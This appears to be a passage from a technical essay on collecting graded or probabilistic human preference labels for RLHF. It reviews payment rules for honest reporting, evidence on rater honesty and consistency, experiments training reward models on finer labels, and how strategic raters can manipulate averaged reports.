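The last column follows from comparing expected multipliers. For example, "moderately sure" has a higher expected multiplier than "I don't know" when 1.4c + 0.5(1 − c) is above 1, which means c is above about 0.56. If raters used this form to predict a panel's choice between A and B, it would divide their beliefs into five intervals, with cuts at about 0.17, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.83. The result is a five-point scale with a defined meaning for every label, much like the Brier-scored one. Once a developer fixes the cut-offs, including how each level compares with skipping, there is again only one incentive-compatible rule that satisfies the axiom, here in a weaker version that requires zero payment if a worker marks every attempted answer as absolutely sure and gets them all wrong.

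More confidence levels would convey more about workers' beliefs, but Shah and Zhou warn in a later version of *Double or Nothing* that extra levels also take workers longer and make their answers noisier. The paper leaves the best number of levels as an open problem.

With T = 2/3, a skip means that the rater's belief is between 1/3 and 2/3, so a developer who wants probabilities should record it as a value near 0.5. Discarding skips would introduce the same bias as discarding the "slightly better" labels.

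### The nine experiments

In 2013 Shah and Zhou tried the rules on nine tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers identified bridges, dog breeds, heads of state, flags and textures, and transcribed number plates, blurred text and audio clips. On each task, 35 workers had to answer every question and received a fixed amount per correct answer, another 35 could skip questions, and another 35 could both skip questions and state a confidence level, for 945 worker-tasks in all.

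On the bridge task, workers who could skip got 7% of the questions they attempted wrong, compared with 23% for those paid a fixed amount per correct answer. Average pay and time were almost the same. Zhou's slides for *Double or Nothing* report that errors fell by 60% for dog breeds and by 50% for a transcription task, on equal budgets and with a quarter of the questions skipped. Across the nine tasks, total spending was similar under all three schemes, and usually a little lower with skips or confidence levels than with fixed pay. Workers who stated confidence levels made more errors on attempted questions than those who could only skip, but fewer than the fixed-pay group. Their more confident answers were more often right.

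Part of the improvement comes from workers skipping hard questions. On the bridge task, they skipped about a fifth of the photographs. If they had guessed on those and got half right, their overall error rate would have been about 16%, still below 23%. Shah and Zhou also compared majority votes of 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks, which is a fairer test because every question gets an answer. In most cases, the majority votes had fewer errors when workers could skip, often fewer than half as many.

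The payments' contribution is harder to determine. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS pointed out that the form and the payment rule had changed together, so the gain might come from the skip button alone. Shah and Zhou replied with three more experiments, involving over 300 workers, in which everyone saw the same form. Multiplying payments and fixed payments produced significantly different data in each experiment, but the reply didn't include the size of the differences. Workers also needed a record of 95% approved work to take part in the nine experiments, which probably kept out many of the careless people the rule is meant to deter. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary because people who spend a few minutes under a payment rule, for a few cents, are unlikely to work out its finer points.

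### Skips on questions of taste

All nine tasks had right answers. To use the rule for preferences, a developer can score raters against a panel's vote on randomly chosen pairs.

The multiplying rule also assumes that a worker's confidence on one question is independent of the others. Another NIPS reviewer doubted that this holds for genuine workers, and for preferences it often fails, because one fact about the panel's taste can settle many pairs at once. Suppose T = 2/3 and two scored pairs both depend on whether the panel likes short answers, which the rater thinks is 60% likely. The rater should skip both, since 60% is below T. Answering one would multiply the expected payment by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. But answering both multiplies it by 0.6 × 1.5² = 1.35, because the two answers will be right or wrong together. A rater with a hunch about the panel therefore gains by answering every pair that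 depends on it, as a rater who was certain would.

Risk also matters more than usual. A rater whose utility grows with the square root of the payment should answer only when c is above √T (about 0.82) instead of T (about 0.67). Shah and Zhou reply that workers do so many small tasks that their hourly pay soon approaches its average. The adding rule avoids the problem with shared tastes and reduces the problem with risk, so it looks better for preference data, even though it pays guessers more.

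Both rules also give raters little reason to read a contentious pair. If T = 2/3 and careful reading would raise a rater's confidence only from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected payment for reading and answering is only 5% higher than for skipping the pair unread, so the rater might reasonably skip it to save time.

Robotics researchers already offer a skip option with no payment attached. Their algorithms often ask people to compare the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, and those pairs can look identical to a person. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) therefore let people skip such comparisons instead of giving noisy answers. In *DAPPER* (2025), people judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, and none once the difference was large enough. When they did choose, they were right over 80% of the time at every level of similarity. An unpaid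 skip option can therefore be informative when people use it honestly, but skipping is also the fastest way for raters paid per comparison to get through their queue.

### Which pair is easier to tell apart?

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asks raters to compare how confident they are about two choices. A rater sees two pairs of robot movements, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then states a preference on that pair only. The rater gives one preference and a ranking of the two pairs instead of two preferences, which should be less tiring. The researchers treat the ranking as information about preference strength and report promising results on standard RLHF benchmarks, particularly classical control problems.

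For language-model responses, ease and strength don't always match. A typo is easy to spot but hardly matters, while a dangerous error in a medical answer may be hard to spot. The query measures strength only if larger differences are also easier to see.

The query itself is not always easy to answer either. In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020), annotators judged which of two images was harder to label. One annotator found this easier than labelling the images for the first two queries, but found the third difficult. Another comment was that the choice is easy as long as you can read one of the two images.

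Nothing guarantees that raters answer these queries honestly. A rater who wants to influence the model can call the pair they care about "easier" and give no preference on the other. A simple payment would guarantee honesty from raters who care only about money, though Feng and colleagues don't propose one. Suppose the developer has a panel vote on both pairs in a random sample of queries, and pays the rater 1 if the panel agrees with the preference they stated. A rater who thinks the panel will prefer A with probability 0.7 on the first pair and 0.55 on the second expects to earn 0.7 by choosing the first pair and 0.55 by choosing the second. Raters therefore do best by choosing the pair whose result they can predict more confidently and stating a preference for the answer they expect to win. Under this payment, a rater should choose the pair with the typo over the pair of medical answers.

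## Can raters give usable numbers, and do models trained on them improve?

In theory, paying raters through lotteries or bets makes honesty their best strategy. But in the laboratory, people reported a known probability less honestly when they knew exactly how the report affected their payment. Honest numbers can also be inconsistent or badly calibrated, though even flawed numbers can help train a reward model. Honesty, consistency, calibration and usefulness for training therefore each need separate evidence.

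### Honesty in the laboratory

An experimenter normally can't tell whether a reported belief is honest, because only the participant knows the belief. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling participants the probability. Students in Pittsburgh learned the chance that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, then reported how likely red was. If the stated chance was eight in ten, the honest answer was 0.8.

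The study paid students through Hossain and Okui's lottery, with a prize of $8. A student who reports a 0.8 probability of red wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. When the chance of red is 80%, the student's overall chance of winning is 84%. Reporting 0.7 lowers it to 83%, and reporting 0.6 lowers it to 80%.

About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment, and each student went through ten rounds. The instructions in every version said that the most accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but the versions differed in what else the students learned about the payment.

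| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | When the chance was 0.5 | When it was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact odds for every possible report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The exact odds, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure, without odds | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

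Students who saw the exact odds misreported about twice as often as those who had to trust the instructions. In the first group, 15% were honest in all ten rounds, compared with 50% in the second. One of the 60 students in the second group asked for the details afterwards.

The false reports tended toward the middle. When the true chance wasn't 0.5, 54% of the false reports from students who saw the odds lay between the true chance and 0.5, and 33% lay between the true chance and the nearer end of the scale. The odds may explain this. Moving from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the better of the two chances of winning the $8 from 96% to 91% and raises the worse one from 36% to 51%, which seems worthwhile to anyone who forgets that the worse case is less likely. One student stayed at 50% "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". The calculator, which did the weighting for students,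 removed the tendency toward the middle but left many false reports. Students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

Hiding the formula may not work for long. In another version, students started with no details but saw after each round how likely their reports had made them to win. They misreported 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two. A rater who checks a weekly score has far more than ten rounds to learn from this kind of feedback.

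Danz and colleagues found that explaining the payment increased false reports with the ordinary quadratic payment too, not only with the lottery. The rate rose from 25.6% to 39.2%, particularly for chances other than 0.5. They also removed the forecasting task and asked 162 people to choose from a list of paired lottery tickets, with a 20% or 30% chance that the red ticket would count. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many tests of this kind in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

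### What the misreports would cost

Under Brier loss, misreporting adds the squared distance between report and belief to the expected loss. The students who saw the odds gave false reports 41.5% of the time, and those reports differed from their beliefs by 0.167 on average, so misreporting added at least 0.012 to their average loss. That minimum is less than a third of the 0.04 that Xenia's forecasts lost when she could give only one bit.

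But the errors all tend toward 0.5, so averaging many raters won't remove them. Danz and colleagues fit a simple model in which the average report is a blend of the true chance and 0.5. The weight on 0.5 was about 15% for true chances of 0.3 and 0.7, and about 29% for 0.2 and 0.8. With those weights, beliefs of 0.7 and 0.8 about two pairs of outputs would produce average reports of about 0.67 and 0.71. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the reward gaps for the two pairs should differ by 0.54, but if the model were trained on such averages, they would differ by only 0.20.

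Stretching the reports back out afterwards would only partly fix the problem. A report of 0.5 may come from someone who believes 0.5 or from someone who believes 0.8 but wants a safe 75%, and we can't distinguish the two with a formula.

Danz and colleagues also found this problem in a second study, about beliefs that the experimenters didn't supply. Participants added numbers in groups of four and then stated the probability that they had come first. Women put their chance 15 percentage points lower than men with similar results when participants didn't see the odds, and 4 points lower when they did. The researchers couldn't recover the larger gap from the reports of participants who saw the odds, and they attribute the difference to the pull toward the middle. The evidence is fairly weak on its own, since the two gaps differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8, but the effect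 is in the same direction as in the urn experiment.

They suggest asking coarser questions with starker incentives, such as which event is most likely, or whether a probability is above a cut-off that matters. This favours the single bets described earlier over stated probabilities. The study they were repeating had paid people $1 for naming their own rank correctly, and its results resembled those of the group that didn't see the odds. That is encouraging for coarse questions, but it isn't a direct comparison of bets and numbers.

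### From honest to accurate

In the urn experiment, many reports were also wrong when honesty wasn't the main difficulty. After reporting the known chance, students saw one ball from the selected urn, and later a second, and updated their reports each time. Working out the correct answer now took some probability theory. In most versions of the experiment, between 25% and 28% of these reports were more than 15 percentage points from the correct answer, and the share was 33% when students saw the odds.

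Most of these large errors would have occurred without any incentive to misreport, so a developer could remove every such incentive and still receive numbers that are often far from the right probability. Raters who judge explanations of compound interest have even less information, because they have no urns to count and only a vague idea of a panel's taste.

### Steadiness

A rater's number isn't usable if it depends on the day or on a trivial change in wording. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of inconsistency in two public datasets where people rate single items from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were.

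The researchers first used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. In PRISM, the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases, but some of those requests were not equally harmful. For the three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

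Some individual ratings are hard to explain as considered judgments. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similarly dangerous requests about a nuclear reactor.

PluriHarms also allows a rough estimate of how this unsteadiness would affect probabilities. The two scores differed by 16.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 21.9, so the average squared difference was about 745. If both ratings contain independent errors of the same size, each has an error variance of half that, or about 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. That much noise in a stated probability would raise its expected Brier loss by 0.037, almost as much as Xenia loses by giving one bit.

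This estimate is probably too high, because it counts real differences between the requests as errors. The noise also shrinks when several raters judge the same pair. It would affect binary choices too. A rater whose true belief is 0.55 but whose impression varies this much would choose the wrong side about 40% of the time. If the form records a probability, the developer can at least see that the rater was near the middle.

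Ghafouri and colleagues found that people whose ratings were less consistent also rated the requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Averaging doesn't remove this pattern either. Leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments.

Strict raters may look more consistent even if they read no more carefully, because someone who scores almost every dangerous request near 100 has little room to vary. Either way, a panel's verdict can depend heavily on which raters the developer keeps. Demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who was inconsistent, so a developer has to repeat some questions to find out.

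These ratings test whether people's judgments are stable, not whether they are honest or calibrated. Calibration can't be checked because no later outcome settles how harmful a request is, and nothing in the data suggests that people were trying to deceive anyone. The ratings also cover single items rather than pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF judgments probably rest on stable preferences, particularly where one response is clearly better.

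### Do strength labels predict other raters' choices?

Strength labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" seem somewhat easier to give than numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tested whether such labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset predict what another rater will choose.

The researchers set aside one rater's judgment of each pair. They kept the pair only if all the other raters preferred the same response, and averaged how strongly those raters preferred it, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Then they checked whether the rater they had set aside chose the same response.

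| Average strength among the other raters | Hidden votes | Hidden rater agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement rises with strength, and the difference of 3.65 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but NVIDIA's data preparation could account for it. NVIDIA keeps the three labels that agree best and drops a pair if those labels are more than two steps apart. Suppose two of the three raters choose "better" for A, which counts as 2. If the third prefers B, that label counts as −1 or lower, at least three steps away, so NVIDIA drops the pair. A dissenting label can remain in the dataset only when the other two are both "slightly better".

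The audit's totals fit this explanation because they match a dataset with exactly three labels per pair, as the filter would leave. If the published labels are the filtered ones, the filter guaranteed the two perfect scores, and the audit provides very little evidence about how well strength predicts an independent rater's choice.

It also doesn't show that the labels are calibrated probabilities, a limitation the paper itself states. The 96% applies only where the other raters were unanimous, which leaves out the pairs that divide people most. A developer who relied on that figure would treat "slightly better" as a near-certain prediction, although the guideline that Liu and colleagues propose assigns it 75%. To find out what probability each label represents, the developer would have to collect new votes on every kind of pair, including those a filter would drop, and count how often the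 new raters agree with the label.

### Training on finer labels

The training experiments that follow test whether a learner can make good use of richer labels. None of them tests what happens when raters try to steer the model.

Liu and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, but no human supplied its graded labels. They scored both responses in each pair of a public dataset with a large reward model that had already trained on those data. They then divided the difference between the scores by a constant and applied the logistic function to get the "exact" probability that response A was better. They used random draws to turn these exact labels into coarser ones.

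Suppose the exact probability is 0.7. The binary label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The three-level label is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. On their five-level scale, which has values of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the label is 0.8 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3. All three labels average 0.7, so they meet the researchers' assumption of unbiased raters by construction.

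They trained two small reward models on each kind of label, five times each. One was based on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the other on Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The table gives the share of pairs the models ranked correctly, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate public test.

| Training label | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
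|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Finer labels made little difference on familiar data but raised scores on RewardBench by about five percentage points. Most of that gain came from adding a middle option to the two-level labels, which raised Llama's score by 3.5 points. Going from three levels to the exact probability added another 1.8 points.

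Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the gain. A binary label is a finer label plus a coin flip, and a flexible model can end up fitting the coin flips. Rademacher complexity measures this risk as the average, over random plus and minus signs, of how closely the best-fitting model's losses can line up with the signs. Because the training loss is linear in the label, the loss on a finer label equals the average loss over the binary labels it could have become. The best fit to an average can't exceed the average of the best fits, so the complexity is never higher for finer labels than for binary ones.

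Lower complexity gives a tighter upper limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. It doesn't guarantee an improvement on any particular dataset, and the argument holds only if the finer labels are unbiased. Raters who shift their reports toward 0.5, or who always round 0.7 to the same label, would bias the labels.

### What ties teach a reward model

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is relevant to the common practice of discarding ties. They kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share labelled as ties.

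When trained without ties, the Gemma model had a cross-entropy loss of 6.48 against the exact probabilities. Always answering 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69, so the model's probabilities were extreme and wrong often enough to be much worse than a constant guess. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties reduced its loss to 0.60. For Llama, the same change reduced the loss from 1.04 to 0.33.

The rankings changed much less. Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, and Llama's stayed at about 77%. Ties mainly taught the models when not to be sure, which an accuracy score barely registers. (Training only on ties failed, as one would expect, since a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same reward.)

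This finding covers only calibration to the reward model that produced the labels. A similar experiment with human votes would show whether ties make a reward model better calibrated to people.

### Strength as a margin

Another way to use strength labels is to require a larger reward gap for stronger preferences. Let d be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. The ordinary loss is −log σ(d). With a margin m, it becomes −log σ(d − m), where m is larger for "much better" than for "slightly better".

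If the gap is 0.85, the ordinary loss pushes it wider with a force of 1 − σ(0.85), or 0.30. A margin of 1 raises that force to 1 − σ(−0.15), or 0.54. The margin therefore gives pairs with strong labels more weight in training. Unlike a soft label, it never stops the loss from pushing the gap wider.

Meta dropped the margin it had used for Llama 2 because the improvement diminished as its dataset grew. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tested margins again on HelpSteer3, using another reward model to judge which of two trained language models gave better answers. A 1-billion-parameter model trained by direct preference optimization with a simple margin won about 50.5% of comparisons against the version trained without one, which is indistinguishable from no effect. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the margin won 58% on a set of 400 prompts and 55%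 on a separate set of 800.

The paper's own method did better, winning 68% and 65% with the larger model. It also corrects for response length and learns how sharply to apply the margin on each prompt. Without that learned adjustment, it won 62% and 57%. SimPO, an existing method that corrects for length but doesn't use strength labels, won 61% and 59%. So it is hard to credit much of the improvement to the labels.

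Results on HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's earlier dataset with strength labels, look similar. Against ordinary direct preference optimization, the paper's method had a win rate of 64.7% and SimPO had 63.0%. With 224 test prompts, that difference is about four prompts. Each result in the main comparison comes from a single training run, so another run could change the order.

### Labels in dollars

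Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers said that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better response.

That is a small drawback if the amounts are informative. To test this, the researchers trained one model on the dollar amounts and another on the binary choices, then compared how well each predicted the amounts on new pairs. The model trained on dollars had a mean squared error 56% lower. This shows that the amounts are partly predictable, though the test favours the dollar-trained model because it was trained on the quantity being measured.

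A smaller experiment gives more persuasive evidence on whether the dollar amounts mean anything to labellers. They compared two models whose answers differed on only three prompts. For each prompt they gave a binary choice and a dollar amount, and then they said which model they preferred overall. If a labeller would pay $5 for the first model's answer on one prompt and $1 for the second model's answer on each of the others, the second model wins by two to one on binary choices but loses by $5 to $2 on dollar amounts.

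Across 401 such cases, training on dollar amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on binary choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the dollar method's choice was acceptable to the labeller in 44 and the binary method's in 16. Cases where the labeller had no preference count for both methods. People's stated amounts therefore mostly agree with their own overall verdicts.

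The gains were less clear when the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset.

| Measure | Trained on binary choices | Trained on dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by dollar amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
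| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both models were barely better than chance on unweighted pairs. The dollar-trained model did better on the pairs that people valued most and worse on style, as its designers intended. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it won about 55% more contests than the other model, which won very few. The two scored about the same on knowledge tests such as MMLU.

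These results depend heavily on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With a weaker constraint, the dollar-trained model ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the binary-trained model 50%, but with a stronger constraint both ranked 34% correctly. The two models also differ in both labels and loss, because the dollar version uses squared error and the binary version uses logistic loss. Training on binary choices with squared error would help separate the effects of the labels and the loss.

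In a separate simulation, a reward model supplied the exact differences in quality, and training on them produced a 50% higher average reward than training on binary choices. The model trained on exact differences had a higher reward after 2,000 steps than the one trained on binary choices had after more than 14,000. Like the experiments by Liu and colleagues, this shows how much a model can gain from accurate graded labels, but not whether people can supply them.

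The labellers' honesty is also untested here. The payments were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that the amounts people state are broadly similar to what they actually pay. The labellers earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with each other. The bonuses, like other payments for agreement, gave them a reason to predict what the others would value. They agreed on about 67% of a small set of shared examples.

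### Model raters

Language models can supply probabilities much more cheaply than people can. A developer can ask a model for a number, or read off the probability that it gives to the answer "A". But these probabilities aren't necessarily calibrated. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the exact labels depended on the constant that divided the reward gap. With a gap of 2, a constant of 1 gives a probability of 0.88, and a constant of 2 gives 0.73. The reward model gives no way to tell which is closer to the share of people who prefer A.

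In 2025, researchers began to train model raters to match how people's votes divide, instead of only the majority's answer. Suppose seven people out of ten prefer the pocket-money story. A model trained on only the majority's answer minimizes its Brier loss by reporting 1, while a model trained on the individual votes minimizes it by reporting 0.7. The developer doesn't need ten votes on every pair, because one vote each on many similar pairs pushes the model toward the same number.

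This kind of training also avoids the problem that Danz and colleagues found. The odds work as intended only if a student understands them, and a partial understanding makes things worse. Training adjusts a model in whatever direction lowers its loss, so nobody has to explain the payment and the model doesn't have to prefer a safe 75%.

But a model rater brings its own errors. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off whenever one model (the student) learns from another model's (the teacher's) probabilities. The probabilities contain less random noise than binary votes, but the student also learns the teacher's biases, and more labels from the same teacher won't correct them. For example, if the teacher overrates long answers, the probabilities it gives them will be consistently too high.

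Checking a model rater takes far fewer votes than measuring people's preferences on every pair. A developer can gather the pairs where the model gives a probability of about 0.7 that people will choose A, draw some at random, and ask one new person about each. By the formula used earlier, about 320 votes are enough to estimate how often people choose A on these pairs to within five percentage points, and the developer can compare that rate with the model's prediction. Measuring the preference on a single pair that precisely would take the same number of votes.

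## Do richer reports give strategic raters more power over the result?

The strongest argument for collecting only binary choices is that some raters may try to steer the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists ideologically motivated labellers, and a company might pay raters to make the model recommend its products. Such raters care about the trained model rather than a score, so they have a reason to exaggerate any number that the developer averages. The gains from training on finer labels came from raters, human or simulated, who weren't trying to steer the model.

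### Exaggeration under averaging

Suppose ten raters each give a number for the pocket-money story, A, and the developer trains on the average. Nine report 0.4 on average. The tenth believes the right number is 0.6 and wants the average to match. An honest report of 0.6 would bring the average to (9 × 0.4 + 0.6)/10 = 0.42, and a report of 1 would bring it to 0.46. Reaching 0.6 would take a report of 2.4, so the tenth rater does best by reporting the highest number the form allows.

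If everyone reasons this way, the probabilities they report turn into binary votes. Suppose seven raters believe 0.7 and three believe 0.2, and each wants the average to match their own belief. Honest reports would average 0.55. But the seven can bring the average to 0.7 by all reporting 1, even if the other three all report 0. Nobody can then gain by changing their own report, and the developer has ten binary votes despite asking for probabilities.

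The result is worse if only some raters exaggerate. If the three report 0 and the seven stay honest, the average is 0.49, so the label favours B even though seven of the ten prefer A. In a binary vote, A would have received 70%.

The three strategic raters have no more power here than they would in a vote. Moving one report from 0 to 1 changes the average of ten reports by 0.1, and switching one vote changes the vote share by the same amount. They gain only relative to the honest raters, who use just part of their influence when they report 0.7, whereas a binary form makes everyone use all of it.

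### One vote per pair, but many pairs

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* formalizes this argument. In its model, raters report only which response they prefer in each pair, and the developer decides each pair separately, by a rule under which an extra vote for a response never lowers its chance of winning. Honest voting is therefore always a best strategy, because voting for the response they prefer can't hurt it in that pair and doesn't affect any other pair. But if how often a rater chooses a response also conveys how strongly they prefer it, the rater has no best report, because a stronger one always does better.

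The paper also proves that ordinary RLHF approaches the honest-voting case when raters always choose the side they prefer. This result requires that the training pairs match the choices the finished model will face, and that the model choose between two given answers at random, with the probabilities the reward model assigns. Most developers instead train the model toward the highest-scoring answer it can find, which changes the incentives.

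Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained equally often on every pair of responses ranks them by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each one wins. They point out that this gives annotators a reason to misreport.

Suppose three raters compare every pair among four explanations: the story A, the formula B, a table C and a bare definition D. The first rater ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. The table below shows how many comparisons each explanation wins.

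| First rater's votes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| For C over B and D over B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

With two dishonest votes, the first rater makes A the winner, although the other two both prefer B. The rater told the truth about A and B and cast only one vote per pair. So a binary form limits the effect of each lie, but a rater gets a vote on every pair. If the model had chosen between two given answers each time, the same lies would have backfired, because the model would sometimes have shown this rater the table or the definition instead of the formula.

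Counting only which answer each rater prefers can also reduce total welfare when nobody lies. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few would be badly hurt by it, the votes don't show the harm. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that the resulting loss of total welfare can be arbitrarily large for random dictatorship, a voting rule that follows the choice of one randomly drawn person. On real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited, and it was smaller where majorities were larger.

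### How one rater can mislead a reward model

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who give binary labels and care only about the final model. Each rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features. A strategic rater labels pairs using false weights. A method is strategyproof here if honest labelling is a best strategy for each rater whatever the others do.

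One of its examples has two raters and two features, which we can call clarity and detail. The first rater cares only about clarity and the second only about detail. Response A scores 0.5 on each feature, while B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on detail. A method that learns each rater's weights and maximizes total reward chooses A, which gives each rater a reward of 0.5. But if the first rater labels pairs as though detail were bad, this cancels the second rater's preference, so the method chooses B and the first rater's reward rises to 0.75. The first rater has no real preference between equally clear responses, and only has to choose the less detailed one in those pairs to get this result.

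The damage can be much greater than the liar's gain. Suppose nine raters choose a useful answer over a neutral one 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of them gives it a reward of about 0.33, or 3 in total. A tenth rater wants a different answer for a trivial reason, and that answer happens to be full of emoji, which no rater cares about. By choosing emoji-heavy answers 96% of the time, the tenth rater appears to give them a reward of about 3.2, which outweighs the other nine combined. These numbers illustrate a construction in which one strategic rater reduces total welfare almost to zero.

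Every label in this example is a single bit, but that doesn't limit the tenth rater's influence, because the method treats consistent choices as strong preferences. If the developer trained one reward model on all the labels instead of adding up ten separate models, the tenth rater would supply only a tenth of that model's labels.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. Suppose ten raters each have a favourite response that the others consider worthless, but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. The second choice gives a total reward of nearly 10, while any one rater's favourite gives about 1.

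The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under that theorem, if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can gain by lying, the rule must always follow one particular voter, called a dictator. A later version covers rules that use chance. If nobody can gain by lying, these rules can only mix dictatorships with choices between two fixed options. In the ten-rater example, the shared second choice is nobody's favourite, so a dictator never picks it. The limit holds even with unlimited binary labels, which would reveal every rater's full reward function, so asking for more detailed reports can't remove it.

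The researchers avoid the limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently. Their method estimates every rater's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose three raters' weights for length are −2, −0.5 and 1. The average and the median are both −0.5, which favors short answers. If the third rater exaggerates to 10, the average rises to 2.5, which favors long answers, but the median stays at −0.5.

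The method also allows for estimation error by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result. It is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can still let a rater gain by lying. The bound on that gain grows with the square root of the number of features and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per rater, which is encouraging for fifteen features but not for thousands. It is also doubtful that features vary independently in practice, since an answer can't usually become much more detailed without becoming longer.

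### Charging raters for their influence

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, keep the richer reports and try to make them honest with payments. Each rater i divides a probability of 1 among the possible answers, giving p_i(a) to answer a. The combined probability of a is proportional to

(Σ p_i(a)^α)^(1/α),

where the developer chooses α. With α = 1, this is the plain average. As α approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as α approaches minus infinity, it becomes the lowest probability that any rater gave the answer.

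They illustrate manipulation with the last of these rules. One rater gives the first answer 0.6, and all the others give it 0.2. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, so the combined probability of the first is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 1/3. If the lone rater instead reports 13/15 (about 0.87), the lowest probability for the second answer falls to 2/15, and the combined probability of the first rises to 0.6, the result that rater wanted. This works however many other raters there are. Under the plain average with ten raters, that rater could raise the combined probability only from 0.24 to 0.28.

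The geometric mean is also vulnerable to a strategic rater. With nine reports of 0.2, a tenth rater can bring the result to 0.6 by reporting 0.99999993. A report of exactly 1 makes the result 1, because it multiplies the other answer's probability by zero. The same problem arises when a developer averages raters' rewards, even if no one types a probability, because the two methods are equivalent under the Bradley–Terry model, as Park and colleagues show. Richer reports therefore give a strategic rater more power than a vote would if the developer averages them on an unbounded scale.

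To discourage manipulation, the mechanism charges raters for the harm that their reports do to others. Let d(p, m) measure how much a rater with opinion p minds a combined result of m. The developer chooses the m that minimizes the sum of these distances and charges rater i

Σ_{j≠i} d(p_j, m) − min_q Σ_{j≠i} d(p_j, q).

The first term is the others' total distance from the actual result. The second is what that total would have been if the developer had ignored rater i. The rater's total loss is therefore everyone's distance from the result, plus an amount they can't change. Since the developer already chooses the result that minimizes total distance from the reported opinions, the rater does best by reporting their own opinion honestly. This is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory.

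With squared distance, the combined result is the plain average, so we can try the mechanism on the first example. Suppose the other nine raters all report 0.4.

| Tenth rater's report | Result | Own distance from 0.6 | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.0324 | 0.0036 | 0.0360 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.0196 | 0.0324 | 0.0520 |

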